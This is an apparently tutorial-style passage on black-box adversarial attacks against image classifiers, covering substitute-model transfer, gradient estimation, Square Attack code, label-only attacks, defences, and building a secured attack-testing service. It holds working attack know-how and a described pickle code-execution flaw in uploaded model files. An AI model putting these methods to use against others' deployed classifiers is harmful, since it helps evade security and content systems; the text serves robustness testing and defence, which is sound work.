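If no suitable network exists, the attacker can train one on the target's own answers. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this with a handful of pictures:

1. Collect a few pictures of the right kind, such as ten of each digit.
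2. Ask the target to label them.
3. Train the substitute on these labels.
4. Make a new picture from each old one by moving every pixel by 0.1, in the direction given by the sign of the substitute's gradient for the target's label. Add the new pictures to the set.
5. Go back to step 2.

Step 4 searches for places where the substitute's output changes quickly, because labels there give the most information about the target's decision boundaries. Generating new pictures from random noise didn't work. Each round doubles the set, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds.

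The target was a digit classifier with 94.97% accuracy, which the researchers had trained through MetaMind, an online service that returned only labels. They attacked the substitute models with FGSM at ε = 0.3 and sent the resulting images to the target.

| Starting pictures | Size after six doublings | Substitute's accuracy | Target's error rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST test digits | 9,600 | 81.20% | 84.24% |
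| 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad | 6,400 | 67.00% | 78.72% |

Inkawhich's white-box FGSM attack caused an error rate of 83.5% at the same budget on another network, so the lack of access weakened the attack only slightly here. Both figures include digits that the target misclassified even without an attack.

Papernot and colleagues repeated the attack on digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered pictures after only 800 queries each. In every case the researchers attacked models made for their own accounts, and they informed the companies. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that customers train the Google service on their own data. The result is therefore weak evidence about ready-made classifiers trained on a company's much larger dataset.

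Digits are also an easy case, because all 3s look much alike. On 32 × 32 pictures of traffic signs, 64% to 69% of the altered pictures fooled the target at ε = 0.3. One substitute started from 1,000 pictures, which six doublings turn into 64,000, more than the 35,000 used to train the target. Adding a fixed number of pictures per round after the first few doublings keeps the total down. With 100 starting pictures, three doublings and then three rounds of 400 new pictures give 800 + 1,200 = 2,000, instead of 6,400 from six doublings.

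### What makes an attack transfer

A more accurate substitute doesn't necessarily produce adversarial examples that transfer better. In the traffic-sign test, examples from a substitute with 60% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from substitutes with 71%.

The substitute's design matters more than Papernot and colleagues suggest when they call its effect limited. Across nine designs, the target's error rate at ε = 0.4 ranged from 43% to 76%. The best design was a copy of the target's, and removing all the convolutional layers caused the largest drop.

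*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 30 transfer attacks on many pairs of modern networks. Adversarial examples transferred well between networks of the same family, such as a small and a large ResNet. Similarity of design was a poor predictor of transfer between families. For instance, adversarial examples transferred readily between ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer.

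Adversarial examples also transfer better between two ordinarily trained networks, or two adversarially trained ones, than from one kind to the other. A tester who attacks an adversarially trained model using an ordinarily trained substitute may therefore overestimate the model's robustness.

A long attack on one substitute can also exploit quirks that the target doesn't share. In the benchmark, momentum attacks transferred less well when they ran for more steps. Attacking several substitutes at once helps, and so does randomly transforming the picture before each gradient computation, much as expectation over transformation helps with cameras. A combination of the two had the highest average success rate of the 98 pairs of methods tested, at 78.5%.

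### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the model returns probabilities, the attacker can compute the loss for any picture, since cross-entropy needs only the probability of the correct class. They can then measure a pixel's slope by nudging it up and down by a small amount h:

slope ≈ (loss with the pixel raised by h − loss with it lowered by h) / 2h

For the toy picture of a 3, the loss is 0.4254 when the pixel is 0.01 brighter and 0.4089 when it is 0.01 darker. The difference divided by 0.02 is about 0.83, the same slope that backpropagation gives.

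These finite differences are slow because they measure one pixel value at a time. A 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so a full gradient takes 301,056 queries. Changing each value in only one direction and comparing the result with the original picture still takes 150,529 queries. At 20 milliseconds per query, this one-direction method needs 50 minutes for one gradient and nearly 17 hours for a 20-step PGD attack. With the weights, the same attack needs 20 forward and 20 backward passes.

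Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, made finite differences usable by updating a small batch of pixel values at a time. Their attack also searches for a low-resolution perturbation before refining it, and concentrates on the pixels that matter most. They report that it did about as well as the white-box Carlini and Wagner attack.

A cheaper estimate changes all the pixels at once. The attacker draws a random direction u, moves the picture a small distance μ along it, and computes

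(loss at x + μu − loss at x) / μ × u

then averages the result over many directions. Suppose a two-pixel picture has slopes of 2 and −1. Along u = (1, 1) the loss rises at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1, which gives an estimate of (1, 1). Along u = (1, −1) it rises at a rate of 3, which gives (3, −3). The average is (2, −1), the true gradient.

An estimate from far fewer directions than pixels is noisy but often good enough. NES, an attack from *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, uses such an estimate. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) ran NES on ImageNet photographs with 60 samples per step and an L∞ budget of 0.05. It fooled a ResNet-50 on 99.3% of them, using an average of 1,406 queries per success. That is less than 1% of the queries needed to estimate a single gradient by finite differences.

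Both kinds of estimate fail if small changes don't affect the output. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) shows this on network-security data instead of images. The paper attacks XGBoost, a model built from decision trees, whose output changes only when an input crosses a threshold. XGBoost's average accuracy over a range of budgets was 0.98 under a finite-difference attack and 0.36 under Square Attack.

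### Square Attack

Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, doesn't estimate a gradient at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, give the algorithm, which looks like this for a single picture under an L∞ budget:

```python
@torch.no_grad()
def square_attack(scores, x, y, eps, queries=10000, p=0.05):
    c, w = x.shape[0], x.shape[-1]

    def lead(picture):                                         # 1
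        s = scores(picture[None])[0].clone()
        right = s[y].item()
        s[y] = -float("inf")
        return right - s.max().item()

    stripes = torch.randint(0, 2, (c, 1, w)) * 2 - 1
    best = (x + eps * stripes).clamp(0, 1)                     # 2
    lowest = lead(best)
    halve_at = (10, 50, 200, 1000, 2000, 4000, 6000, 8000)
    for i in range(1, queries):
        if lowest < 0:                                         # 3
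            break
        share = p / 2 ** sum(i >= t for t in halve_at)
        h = max(1, round(share ** 0.5 * w))                    # 4
        r, k = torch.randint(0, w - h + 1, (2,)).tolist()
        sign = torch.randint(0, 2, (c, 1, 1)) * 2 - 1
        new = best.clone()
        patch = x[:, r:r+h, k:k+h] + eps * sign                # 5
        new[:, r:r+h, k:k+h] = patch.clamp(0, 1)
        value = lead(new)
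        if value < lowest:                                     # 6
            best, lowest = new, value
    return best
```

1. Measure the correct class's lead over the best wrong class. This takes one query.
2. Start with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, every colour channel goes up or down by ε at random.
3. Stop once the lead is negative, because the label is then wrong.
4. Choose the size of the square. On a 224-pixel picture it starts at 50 × 50, about 5% of the area, and shrinks to 3 × 3 by the end.
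5. Put the square at a random position and set each colour channel inside it to the original value plus or minus ε.
6. Keep the new picture only if the lead has fallen.

The schedule in the code is for 10,000 queries, so a different limit needs different halving points.

Squares work well because a convolution processes small square patches. A 3 × 3 filter fits in 16 positions inside a 6 × 6 square, 14 inside a 4 × 9 rectangle of the same area, and none inside a 2 × 18 strip. In tests on a ResNet-50, changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average, while changing squares with one sign per colour channel took 73.

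The stripes alone are surprisingly effective. On another network, VGG-16, the median number of queries was 1, so at least half of the successful attacks needed no search.

With a limit of 10,000 queries and a budget of 0.05, Square Attack fooled ResNet-50 and VGG-16 on every tested photograph and Inception v3 on all but 0.3%. Under an L2 budget of 5, its failure rate on Inception v3 rose to 7.1%.

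### Labels only

When the model returns only a label, most small changes to a correctly classified picture leave the label the same, so the attacker learns nothing from them. Label-only attacks therefore start from a picture that the model already misclassifies and bring it closer to the original.

The Boundary Attack, by Brendel and colleagues, starts an untargeted attack from random noise and a targeted one from any picture that the model puts in the target class. It then repeats these steps:

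1. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original.
2. If the picture is still misclassified, take a small step towards the original.
3. Keep the result if it is still misclassified. Otherwise, go back.

The attack adjusts its step sizes as it runs. A smooth boundary is nearly flat up close, so about half of the sideways steps should stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the curve of the boundary, and the attack shortens them.

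Given enough queries, the Boundary Attack can rival a white-box attack. On a ResNet-50, its median squared perturbation was less than half that of the Carlini and Wagner attack at its default settings, though a third larger than DeepFool's. But the attack wastes many queries, because after a rejected step it returns to the previous point and uses nothing from that step to choose the next one.

HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, uses the failures too. Each round has three parts:

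1. **Find the boundary.** Try the picture halfway between the misclassified one and the original, then keep halving the interval that contains the boundary. Ten queries narrow a distance of 10 to about 0.01.
2. **Estimate the direction.** Add many tiny random perturbations to the boundary picture. Count each one as +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right, multiply it by that number, and average.
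3. **Jump.** Move along the average direction, away from the correct class. If the new picture is classified correctly, halve the step until it isn't.

Suppose the boundary picture has two pixels, and the label is wrong whenever the first pixel goes up. The perturbations (1, 1) and (1, −1) make the label wrong, so they keep their signs. The perturbations (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) leave the label right, so they are flipped to (1, −1) and (1, 1). The average of all four is (1, 0), which is the correct direction because it raises the first pixel and ignores the second. The first round uses 100 perturbations, and later rounds use more.

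The table shows the median L2 distance from the original after a given number of queries, for untargeted attacks on ResNets.

| Dataset and attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

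HopSkipJump finds adversarial examples within the usual L2 budget of 0.5 for more than half of the CIFAR-10 images in 5,000 queries. Targeted attacks are much harder. On ImageNet, the median distance for targeted HopSkipJump was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries.

Later attacks need fewer queries. *ADBA* (2024) reports that its method significantly outperformed four leading label-only attacks on six ImageNet models.

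### Queries and success compared

The next table compares the query-based attacks on ImageNet, all untargeted and run against a ResNet-50 with an L∞ budget of 0.05. The figures for NES and Square Attack come from Dashtbani and colleagues, and those for the label-only attacks follow from the median distances that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright report.

| Attack | What the model returns | Queries per photograph | Photographs fooled |
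|---|---|---|---|
| Finite differences | Scores | 150,529 for one gradient | – |
| NES | Scores | 1,406 on average | 99.3% |
| Square Attack | Scores | 74 on average | 100% |
| HopSkipJump | Label | Between 1,000 and 5,000 | Half |
| Boundary Attack | Label | Between 5,000 and 20,000 | Half |

The comparison is rough, since the label-only tests used just 100 photographs and the Boundary Attack was designed for L2. Still, Andriushchenko and colleagues report a median of 11 queries for Square Attack on the same type of network, so hiding the scores multiplies the queries needed to attack a typical photograph by around a hundred or more.

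Transfer takes the least work per picture but is the least certain to succeed, because the attacker gets no feedback on how to improve an example that fails. Combining it with queries works better than either alone. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, the best score-based attack and the best label-only attack both used a substitute model's gradient to guide the next attempt.

The number of queries an attack needs also depends on the image and the network. Zheng and colleagues found that some photographs resisted every query-based attack or needed very many queries. These photographs tended to lie far from the decision boundary. ConvNeXt and a vision transformer were generally harder to fool than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Measuring query counts on the model being tested is therefore more reliable than using published averages.

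### What the defender can do

**Limiting queries** stops only attacks that need a great many of them. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright mention a commercial image service that allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that rate, computing one gradient by finite differences takes 84 minutes, but an average NES attack takes 47 seconds and an average Square Attack 2.5 seconds. A daily cap or a price per query makes attacking thousands of pictures slower or more expensive, but may barely affect an attacker who needs to fool the model only once. Tight limits also inconvenience honest customers.

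**Monitoring queries** can help detect an attack because the search sends many nearly identical pictures in a short time. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suggest that a service could treat this as fraud, and Papernot and colleagues note that large numbers of queries are easy to detect. These are arguments, not measurements of how well a monitor works. Monitoring should be most useful against label-only attacks, which need thousands of queries. There is little to detect when the attacker searches on a borrowed substitute model and sends the target only the finished picture. Monitoring can also raise false alarms, since consecutive frames from an ordinary video are nearly identical too. Owners can measure false alarms by running a monitor on their own normal traffic, and missed attacks by running it on logs of their own test attacks.

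**Random logit scaling**, which Dashtbani and colleagues proposed in July 2026, makes the scores unreliable. For each query, the defence multiplies all the logits by one random positive number. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change, but the probabilities do. The toy picture of a 3 normally gets a probability of 0.66. With a multiplier of 0.5 it gets 0.50, and with 5 it gets 0.99. An attacker who changes a few pixels can't tell whether the change or the multiplier moved the score.

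The table shows the share of ImageNet photographs on which each attack succeeded against a ResNet-50. The SignHunter attack estimates only the signs of the gradient. The noise defence adds a little random noise to each incoming picture.

| | No defence | Random noise | Random logit scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy lost | – | 2.1 points | 0 |
| NES | 99.3% | 83.8% | 56.9% |
| Square Attack | 100% | 75.5% | 48.5% |
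| SignHunter | 100% | 52.2% | 21.4% |

This is a real improvement for a defence that needs no training, but Square Attack still fools nearly half of the photographs. Its successes took 14 queries on average, down from 74. The average probably fell because the stripes and the first few squares still fool the vulnerable pictures, while the longer searches now fail and are no longer counted.

The defence also looked weaker in a larger test. Square Attack succeeded on 43% of a sample of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, but on 53% of all 10,000 test pictures.

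An attacker who knows about the defence can send each picture several times and average the scores. In a CIFAR-10 test with 1,000 search steps, averaging ten queries per step raised Square Attack's success rate from 36% to 43% when the multiplier ranged from 0.5 to 1,000, and from 40% to 55% when it ranged from 0.5 to 10. Dashtbani and colleagues accept that enough repetition could remove the randomness, though this would take many queries.

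An attacker may do better by using the DLR loss than by averaging, however. Multiplying every logit by the same number doesn't change this loss, and the attacker can compute it from the returned probabilities by taking logarithms. Very large multipliers would make the smaller probabilities round to zero and spoil the calculation for some queries, but this doesn't happen if the service returns the scaled logits themselves, as the paper's threat model assumes. Anyone considering this defence should test it with such a loss first.

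An earlier defence called AAA failed in a similar way. It alters the scores in a fixed pattern to send attackers in the wrong direction, and it held Square Attack to a 46% success rate on CIFAR-10. Dashtbani and colleagues raised the success rate to 81% by making the attack reverse direction whenever it got stuck, using an average of about 2,900 queries.

Random scaling also makes the reported confidence less reliable for honest users. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 2.7% to 4.5% with the widest range of multipliers. The defence doesn't protect against HopSkipJump, which doesn't use the scores, or against transfer attacks. An owner whose users don't need probabilities could get at least as much protection against score-based attacks by returning only the label.

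**Adversarial training** can protect against transfer attacks. Brendel and colleagues cite a version that trains the model on adversarial examples made for several other networks. This version withstood nearly all the attacks in a 2017 competition. Unlike query limits, monitoring and altered scores, adversarial training changes which pictures fool the model, so it can help even when the attacker sends only one picture.

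## Running the attack as a service

An attack service lets people test a model without installing attack code or handling the model's weights. A user sends a picture, its correct label and the name of a model that the service's owner controls. The service runs an attack and returns the altered picture, along with the labels the model gave the original and altered pictures. It should also report the size of the perturbation, the attack settings and the exact version of the model, because nobody can interpret the altered picture without them.

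The service needs to report one of four outcomes: the attack worked, the model was already wrong, the search finished without success, or the search ran out of time. If it reports the last three simply as "failed", users can't tell whether the model resisted the attack.

### KServe's ready-made example

KServe is open-source software that runs models as web services on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers (packaged programs) across many machines. KServe's *Using ART to get adversarial examples for MNIST classifications* deploys a digit classifier together with an attack from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). One file, *art.yaml*, describes both. Here it is slightly condensed and reordered:

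```yaml
apiVersion: serving.kserve.io/v1beta1
kind: InferenceService
metadata:
  name: artserver
spec:
  explainer:                  # runs the attack
    art:
      type: SquareAttack
      config:
        nb_classes: "10"
  predictor:                  # runs the digit classifier
    containers:
      - name: predictor
        image: aipipeline/art-server:mnist-predictor
```

KServe uses the word "explainer" for a component that helps people understand a model's predictions, and the attack fills that role here. The command `kubectl apply -f art.yaml` starts both containers, and `kubectl get inferenceservice` prints the service's address. An attack then runs as follows:

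1. A script sends a digit and its label to the address ending in `:explain`, in the form `{"instances": [image, label]}`.
2. The explainer runs Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help.
3. For each attempt, the explainer sends the changed digit to the predictor and reads the answer.
4. When the predictor gets the label wrong, the explainer returns the altered digit. The script shows it beside the original, with the predicted label above each.

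The user can end the script's command with a number from 0 to 9,999 to select a different MNIST digit, or with a file path to send their own picture.

The attack needs only the predictor's outputs, so it works with any kind of model and the weights never leave the predictor's container. A deployment can also include a "transformer", KServe's name for a component that prepares the inputs. According to KServe's *Control Plane API*, the explainer calls the transformer when there is one, so the attack's inputs also go through the real preprocessing.

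The script prints "Unable to find an adversarial example" when the search doesn't succeed in the time it has. The deployment file doesn't set a perturbation budget or a query limit, so the message isn't evidence of robustness until the tester has looked up the defaults for both.

The other common failure is a 504 error, which means the gateway in front of the service timed out before the service replied. KServe recommends giving the explainer more computing resources or letting it try fewer samples. Extra copies of the predictor won't shorten a single attack, because each attempt depends on the result of the previous one. If the predictor takes 20 milliseconds per picture, 10,000 attempts take 200 seconds however many copies are running. KServe also has a `timeout` setting for each component, but the gateway may have its own limit.

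KServe appears to still ship the example. The API reference for version 0.15 lists ART as the only built-in explainer and Square Attack as its only type. Spolti (2026), in *Announcing KServe v0.18*, doesn't mention ART. Almost all of that April 2026 release concerns language models. The instructions have hardly changed since the documentation for version 0.10. The feature therefore looks available but neglected, and a tester should check that the container images still download before planning around it. KServe uses the latest version of the explainer by default, so the tester should also set `runtimeVersion` to a specific version to keep results comparable from month to month.

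Anyone who wants PGD instead can supply their own container as the explainer. TrustyAI's *KServe explainer* does this for two methods that estimate how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. A PGD container would have to load the model's weights itself, since the predictor returns only predictions.

### Browser, web page or job queue

An attack can also run on the user's own computer. *adversarial.js*, which Kenny Song released in 2020 as a graduate student at the University of Tokyo, runs entirely in the browser. Song said in TechTalks' *Create adversarial examples with this interactive JavaScript tool* (2020) that it was meant as a lightweight demo for a static web page, with code that users could inspect and change. A visitor chooses a model, a picture, a target label and an attack, and might make the model classify a stop sign as a 120 km/h sign.

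The design costs its owner almost nothing to run because each visitor's computer runs the attack. But the browser has to download the weights, so the design suits only models that the owner is willing to publish. The models also have to be small. According to adversarial.js' *Non-Technical FAQ*, the digit classifier has a single layer of 128 hidden units, and the ImageNet classifier is MobileNet V2, a network designed for phones.

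The default settings in adversarial.js make the attacks faster but weaker. Its documentation lists ten steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.1 for the basic iterative method, so a pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if all ten steps go in the same direction. The Carlini and Wagner attack runs for 100 steps with the constant fixed at 5, instead of searching for the smallest constant that works, so its perturbations are probably larger than necessary. TechTalks found that the attacks often only lowered the model's confidence in the correct label, which makes the page useful for teaching but a poor way to measure robustness.

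Hosted pages, which run the attack on a server, go back at least to *Adversarial-Playground* (2017), a visualisation tool built on TensorFlow. *Adversarial Attack Demo*, the ResNet-18 page from earlier sections, is a recent, very short example. One Python file loads the network, draws the sliders and runs the attack when a visitor presses a button. The weights stay on the server, but all visitors share one processor, and each must wait with the page open.

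A job queue separates the request from the work. Rao, in *AO8*, describes a student project with this design. AO8 tests security classifiers on tables of data, not pictures, but the structure would be the same for either:

1. The web application stores the uploaded model and data, and writes a row for the job in a database.
2. It puts the job's number on a queue and replies to the user at once.
3. A separate worker program takes the next number, fetches the files and runs the attacks.
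4. The worker saves the results and marks the job as done.
5. The user's browser asks for the job's status every few seconds and shows the report when it is ready.

| Design | Where the attack runs | Who holds the weights | How the result arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial.js | Visitor's browser | Every visitor | On the page |
| Adversarial Attack Demo | Shared server | Server | In the same request |
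| KServe with ART | Explainer container | Predictor container | In the same request |
| AO8 | Background worker | File storage and worker | After repeated status checks |

For a 40-step attack on one small picture, a direct reply is fast enough and simpler than a queue, which also needs a database, a queue server and a worker. A queue is worthwhile when a job covers a whole test set or a large network, because no gateway has to wait for the job to finish.

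### A worker that returns the right picture

The function below does the worker's main job. It uses the earlier *pgd* function and assumes that the images are in colour and that the network runs on the CPU and normalises its own input.

```python
from torchvision.io import ImageReadMode, decode_png, encode_png

def run_job(job):
    model = MODELS[job["model"]]                               # 1
    raw = torch.frombuffer(bytearray(job["png"]), dtype=torch.uint8)
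    x = decode_png(raw, mode=ImageReadMode.RGB)[None] / 255
    y = torch.tensor([job["label"]])                           # 2
    torch.manual_seed(job["seed"])                             # 3
    x_adv = pgd(model, x, y, eps=8/255, step=2/255, steps=40)
    levels = (x_adv * 255).round().to(torch.uint8)             # 4
    with torch.no_grad():
        before = model(x).argmax(1).item()
        after = model(levels / 255).argmax(1).item()           # 5
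    return encode_png(levels[0]), before, after
```

1. Look the model up by name in a fixed list of models that the owner has registered.
2. Take the correct label from the request and keep it for the whole attack.
3. Set the random seed, so the same job can run again with the same starting point.
4. Round to whole brightness levels.
5. Classify the rounded picture, which is the one the user will receive.

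Step 2 affects whether the attack succeeds. *Adversarial Attack Demo* has no label, so each step of its PGD loop moves the picture away from the network's current top answer. Once the network classifies a dog as a cat, the next step moves the picture away from "cat", possibly back to "dog". The loop returns the last picture, whether or not it still fools the network. The page's PGD also takes its steps in normalised units, so with the default ten steps no pixel can move by more than about 0.016, roughly half the stated budget of 0.03.

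#### Runtimes without gradients

Companies often convert a trained network to a format made for fast predictions, such as ONNX, and the software that runs it may be unable to compute gradients. Rao instead estimated the gradient with finite differences and passed the estimate to ART as an ordinary gradient. Rao found this noticeably slower than using a real gradient, even on tabular data. For an MNIST digit, each estimate takes 785 predictions, so 40 steps take 31,400.

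The better fix is to run the attack on the original PyTorch model, then send the resulting picture to the converted one. The two models should give nearly the same logits for an ordinary picture, and if they don't, the conversion has changed the model. If the original no longer exists, the tester can use a black-box attack instead. *ART BlackBox Classifier*, a notebook for the same library, runs one such attack, HopSkipJump, against a model behind an IBM web service.

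Many PyTorch serving programs also turn off gradients by wrapping every prediction in `no_grad()` or `inference_mode()`, and an attack run inside that wrapper stops with an error.

#### Gradients shared between requests

A server usually loads one copy of the network for all its users. *Adversarial Attack Demo* calls `loss.backward()` on that copy, which computes a gradient for every weight as well as for the picture, and PyTorch adds each visitor's weight gradients to those of all earlier visitors. The returned picture is still correct, because the attack uses only the picture's gradient. But the server computes weight gradients it doesn't need and keeps about 47 MB of them in memory. If someone later trained that copy without clearing these gradients, the first update would be meaningless.

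If the code keeps the picture, label or gradient in a global variable and two requests overlap, one user's attack can take a step with the other's gradient. To prevent this, each request should have its own copy of the picture and call `torch.autograd.grad`, which returns the gradient without storing it on the model. Calling `model.eval().requires_grad_(False)` once at start-up freezes the weights and turns off dropout. No request should change those settings afterwards, because the change would affect every user.

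#### Memory and batching

An attack must keep each layer's output until the step is over because backpropagation needs it again, whereas ordinary prediction can discard it once the next layer has used it. The small MNIST network produces about 69,000 numbers per digit, or 0.27 MB. A batch of 64 digits needs about 18 MB, but all 10,000 test digits at once would need 2.7 GB. The worker should therefore split large jobs into batches and limit how many run at the same time. In KServe, `containerConcurrency` sets this limit for each container.

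The choice of attack can matter even more than the size of the network. JSMA, an older attack in adversarial.js, evaluates every pair of pixel values and changes the pair that helps the attack most. A CIFAR-10 picture has 4.7 million pairs, and a 224 × 224 colour photograph has 11.3 billion. Storing one four-byte number per pair for the photograph would take 45 GB. Song used a variant that evaluates single pixels instead, which reportedly works about as well on small pictures.

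Batching pictures makes better use of a graphics card, but only if the attack can process each picture independently, as the *pgd* function already does. If users choose different budgets, the worker can group jobs that have the same settings.

KServe can also combine requests automatically, by holding each one for a short time in case others arrive. This slows down Square Attack on a single picture, because each attempt can't begin until the previous answer arrives. If the predictor holds each request for 50 milliseconds, that adds 50 seconds over 1,000 attempts.

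#### Timeouts and random seeds

The worker should have a shorter deadline than the gateway. It can check the clock after each step and, when time runs out, return the best picture so far with the number of steps completed. The user then gets a result marked as incomplete instead of a 504 error. Longer searches are best run through a queue, particularly since gateways differ in their support for timeouts. Spolti reports that KServe v0.18 added a setting for Google's gateway, which doesn't support timeouts on individual routes.

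PGD starts from a random point, so two runs on the same picture can end differently. Recording the seed makes a surprising result easier to reproduce. However, PyTorch's default random number generator is shared, so in a program that handles several requests at once, one request can reset the seed or use up numbers while another is running. Running one job at a time in each worker process avoids this. Even with the same seed, different hardware can round numbers differently, so the service should also save the altered picture.

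#### The file format

The worker returns a PNG because saving the image as a JPEG can remove part of the perturbation. *Adversarial Attack Demo* measures the perturbation and predicts the label from decimal pixel values, then drops the decimals to make the picture that visitors see. It can therefore display "ATTACK SUCCESS" for a picture that no longer fools the network. The code also leaves the file format to the web library, which may use a lossy one.

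### What an attack costs

Inkawhich's FGSM tutorial gives a rough estimate of the time per attack. It attacks 10,000 digits at seven perturbation budgets, or about 70,000 one-step attacks, in about 153 seconds, which is about 2.2 milliseconds per attack.

If every PGD step takes as long as a whole one-step attack, 40 steps take 87 milliseconds per digit, and the full test set takes about 15 minutes. This estimate assumes the same computer, one digit at a time and no early stopping. It is probably too high, because each one-step attack also includes loading the digit and classifying the result. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, and those passes account for all the time, 40 steps take about 66 milliseconds and the test set takes about 11 minutes.

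| Job on the small MNIST network | Time | Cost at an assumed $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One digit, one step | 2.2 ms | Practically nothing |
| One digit, 40 steps | 87 ms | $0.00002 |
| 10,000 digits, 40 steps | 15 minutes | $0.24 |
| 10,000 digits, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 4.9 hours | $4.90 |

One worker could handle about 11 digits a second. If 1,000 requests arrived together, the last user would wait about a minute and a half. Processing requests in batches would reduce the waiting time and the cost.

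These figures don't carry over to larger networks. *Auto-ART* lists the time for a full AutoAttack run on an A100, a powerful data-centre graphics card, as 1,080 seconds for a ResNet-18 and 5,420 seconds for a very large wide ResNet. At an assumed $2 an hour, the longer run costs about $3. Elsewhere, the same paper lists around 360 seconds per model for full AutoAttack, which is hard to reconcile with those times. Timing the attack on 100 pictures with the actual model and multiplying would give a better estimate. Computing is likely to cost little compared with building and securing the service.

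### Old adversarial pictures and new models

A service that stores its results soon has a collection of pictures that fool the model. Testing each new version of the model on them can be badly misleading, because the attack computed those pictures for the old weights.

Suppose the old model changes its answer at a perturbation size of 0.063, and the attack stopped at 0.065. After retraining, the model changes its answer at 0.070. It now classifies the stored picture correctly, but an attacker needs only a slightly larger change than before. Retraining can also move the decision boundary closer in some other direction, which makes the model easier to fool even though it classifies every stored picture correctly.

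Reusing old adversarial pictures on a new version of the model is effectively a transfer attack, with the previous version as the substitute. If the pictures still fool the model, that is evidence of weakness, but if they don't, the tester has learned little and has to run the attack again. The same is true when only the preprocessing changes, for example because an update to an image library resizes pictures differently. Storing a hash (a short fingerprint of a file) of the weights and the preprocessing code with each picture lets the tester see which pictures are out of date.

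### Using the attack as a release test

Software teams often run automatic tests that block a new version if something has broken. An attack can be one of them. The test needs a fixed set of pictures, a fixed attack and budget, and a minimum robust accuracy that the team sets before it sees the result:

```python
weak = robust_accuracy(undefended_model, pictures)
new = robust_accuracy(candidate, pictures)
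assert weak <= 0.02, "The attack no longer works"
assert new >= 0.45, "The new model is too easy to fool"
```

The first check detects a broken attack, which would let every model pass. If a library update stops the gradient from reaching the pixels, the candidate's robust accuracy rises to its clean accuracy and the release goes ahead. Running the attack on an undefended model exposes the fault, because that model should score close to zero. A third check, on clean accuracy, stops a team from making the model more robust by making it less accurate on unmodified images.

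A 45% threshold makes sense only for a model with some defence. An undefended network scores close to zero at the usual budget regardless of changes, so the test would always fail and could not detect a decline. For an undefended network, the team can use a much smaller budget at which the current version classifies about half the attacked pictures correctly, or track the median size of the smallest successful perturbation.

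The measured robust accuracy also varies by chance, and with 1,000 pictures and a robust accuracy near 45%, it typically differs from the true figure by about 1.6 percentage points. If the team drew new pictures for each test, a model whose true robust accuracy is 47% would fail a 45% threshold about one time in ten. Using the same pictures every time makes versions easier to compare, as long as nobody trains on them.

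*Auto-ART* includes a release test of this kind. It compares the results with set thresholds and writes a report in SARIF, a standard format for the findings of code-checking tools, so a team's build system can read it. The paper recommends testing several norms and judging a model by its worst result. In its example, a leading CIFAR-10 model passes a 40% threshold with a robust accuracy of 70.69% under L∞ attacks, but its accuracy drops by 23.5 points when several norms are tested. The advice is sound, but the example doesn't show it changing the outcome, because the model would still pass at 47.19%.

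Combined scores make poor thresholds. *Auto-ART* also calculates a security score:

0.4 × clean accuracy + 0.4 × (1 − average attack success) + 0.2 × certified share

The certified share is the proportion of pictures for which a mathematical guarantee rules out any successful attack within the budget. If two versions have no certified pictures, one with 85% clean accuracy against which 40% of attacks succeed gets the same score, 0.58, as one with 95% clean accuracy against which 50% succeed. A team that looked only at the score would miss the rise in successful attacks. Averaging over attacks can also hide a strong attack among several weak ones. Rao warns users of AO8 about this too, and considers its table of separate attacks more important than its overall score.

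### Securing the service

The attack service stores data an intruder would want, including the model's weights, users' pictures and working adversarial examples. It also lets people run a white-box attack without seeing the weights, so an owner who opens the service to everyone gives up much of the protection gained by keeping the production model's weights secret.

#### Untrusted model files

Many tools save models in Python's *pickle* format, and loading a pickle file can run code contained in it. NVD's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes this flaw in ART. In versions up to 1.20.1, ART's component for Kubeflow, a machine-learning platform, loads weights without restricting the file to plain data. An attacker who can put a file in the storage area, or change the `model_id` setting to point to another file, can run code on the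 tester's machine.

AO8's design has a similar weakness. It checks an uploaded model by trying to load it, and it loads scikit-learn models with pickle. Code in a malicious file would therefore run during the check, before AO8 could reject the file. AO8 encrypts the files it stores, which protects users' models from anyone who gains access to the storage but doesn't prevent this attack.

The safest policy is to accept no model uploads. The owner registers models from their own training system and records a hash of each file, which the worker checks before loading the model. Loading with `torch.load(..., weights_only=True)` limits the file to weights and other simple data. If outsiders must be able to upload models, the system should run each one in a separate container without network access or passwords, then delete the container.

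#### Uploaded pictures

Pictures are less dangerous than model files, but a small compressed file can become very large when unpacked. An all-white picture of 50,000 × 50,000 pixels in three colours compresses to a small file but takes up 7.5 GB once unpacked. The network takes pictures of one size, so the service can read the dimensions from the file's header and reject any other size before unpacking. It should also limit the file size, accept only PNG and store the file under a name it generates.

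#### Logins and registered models

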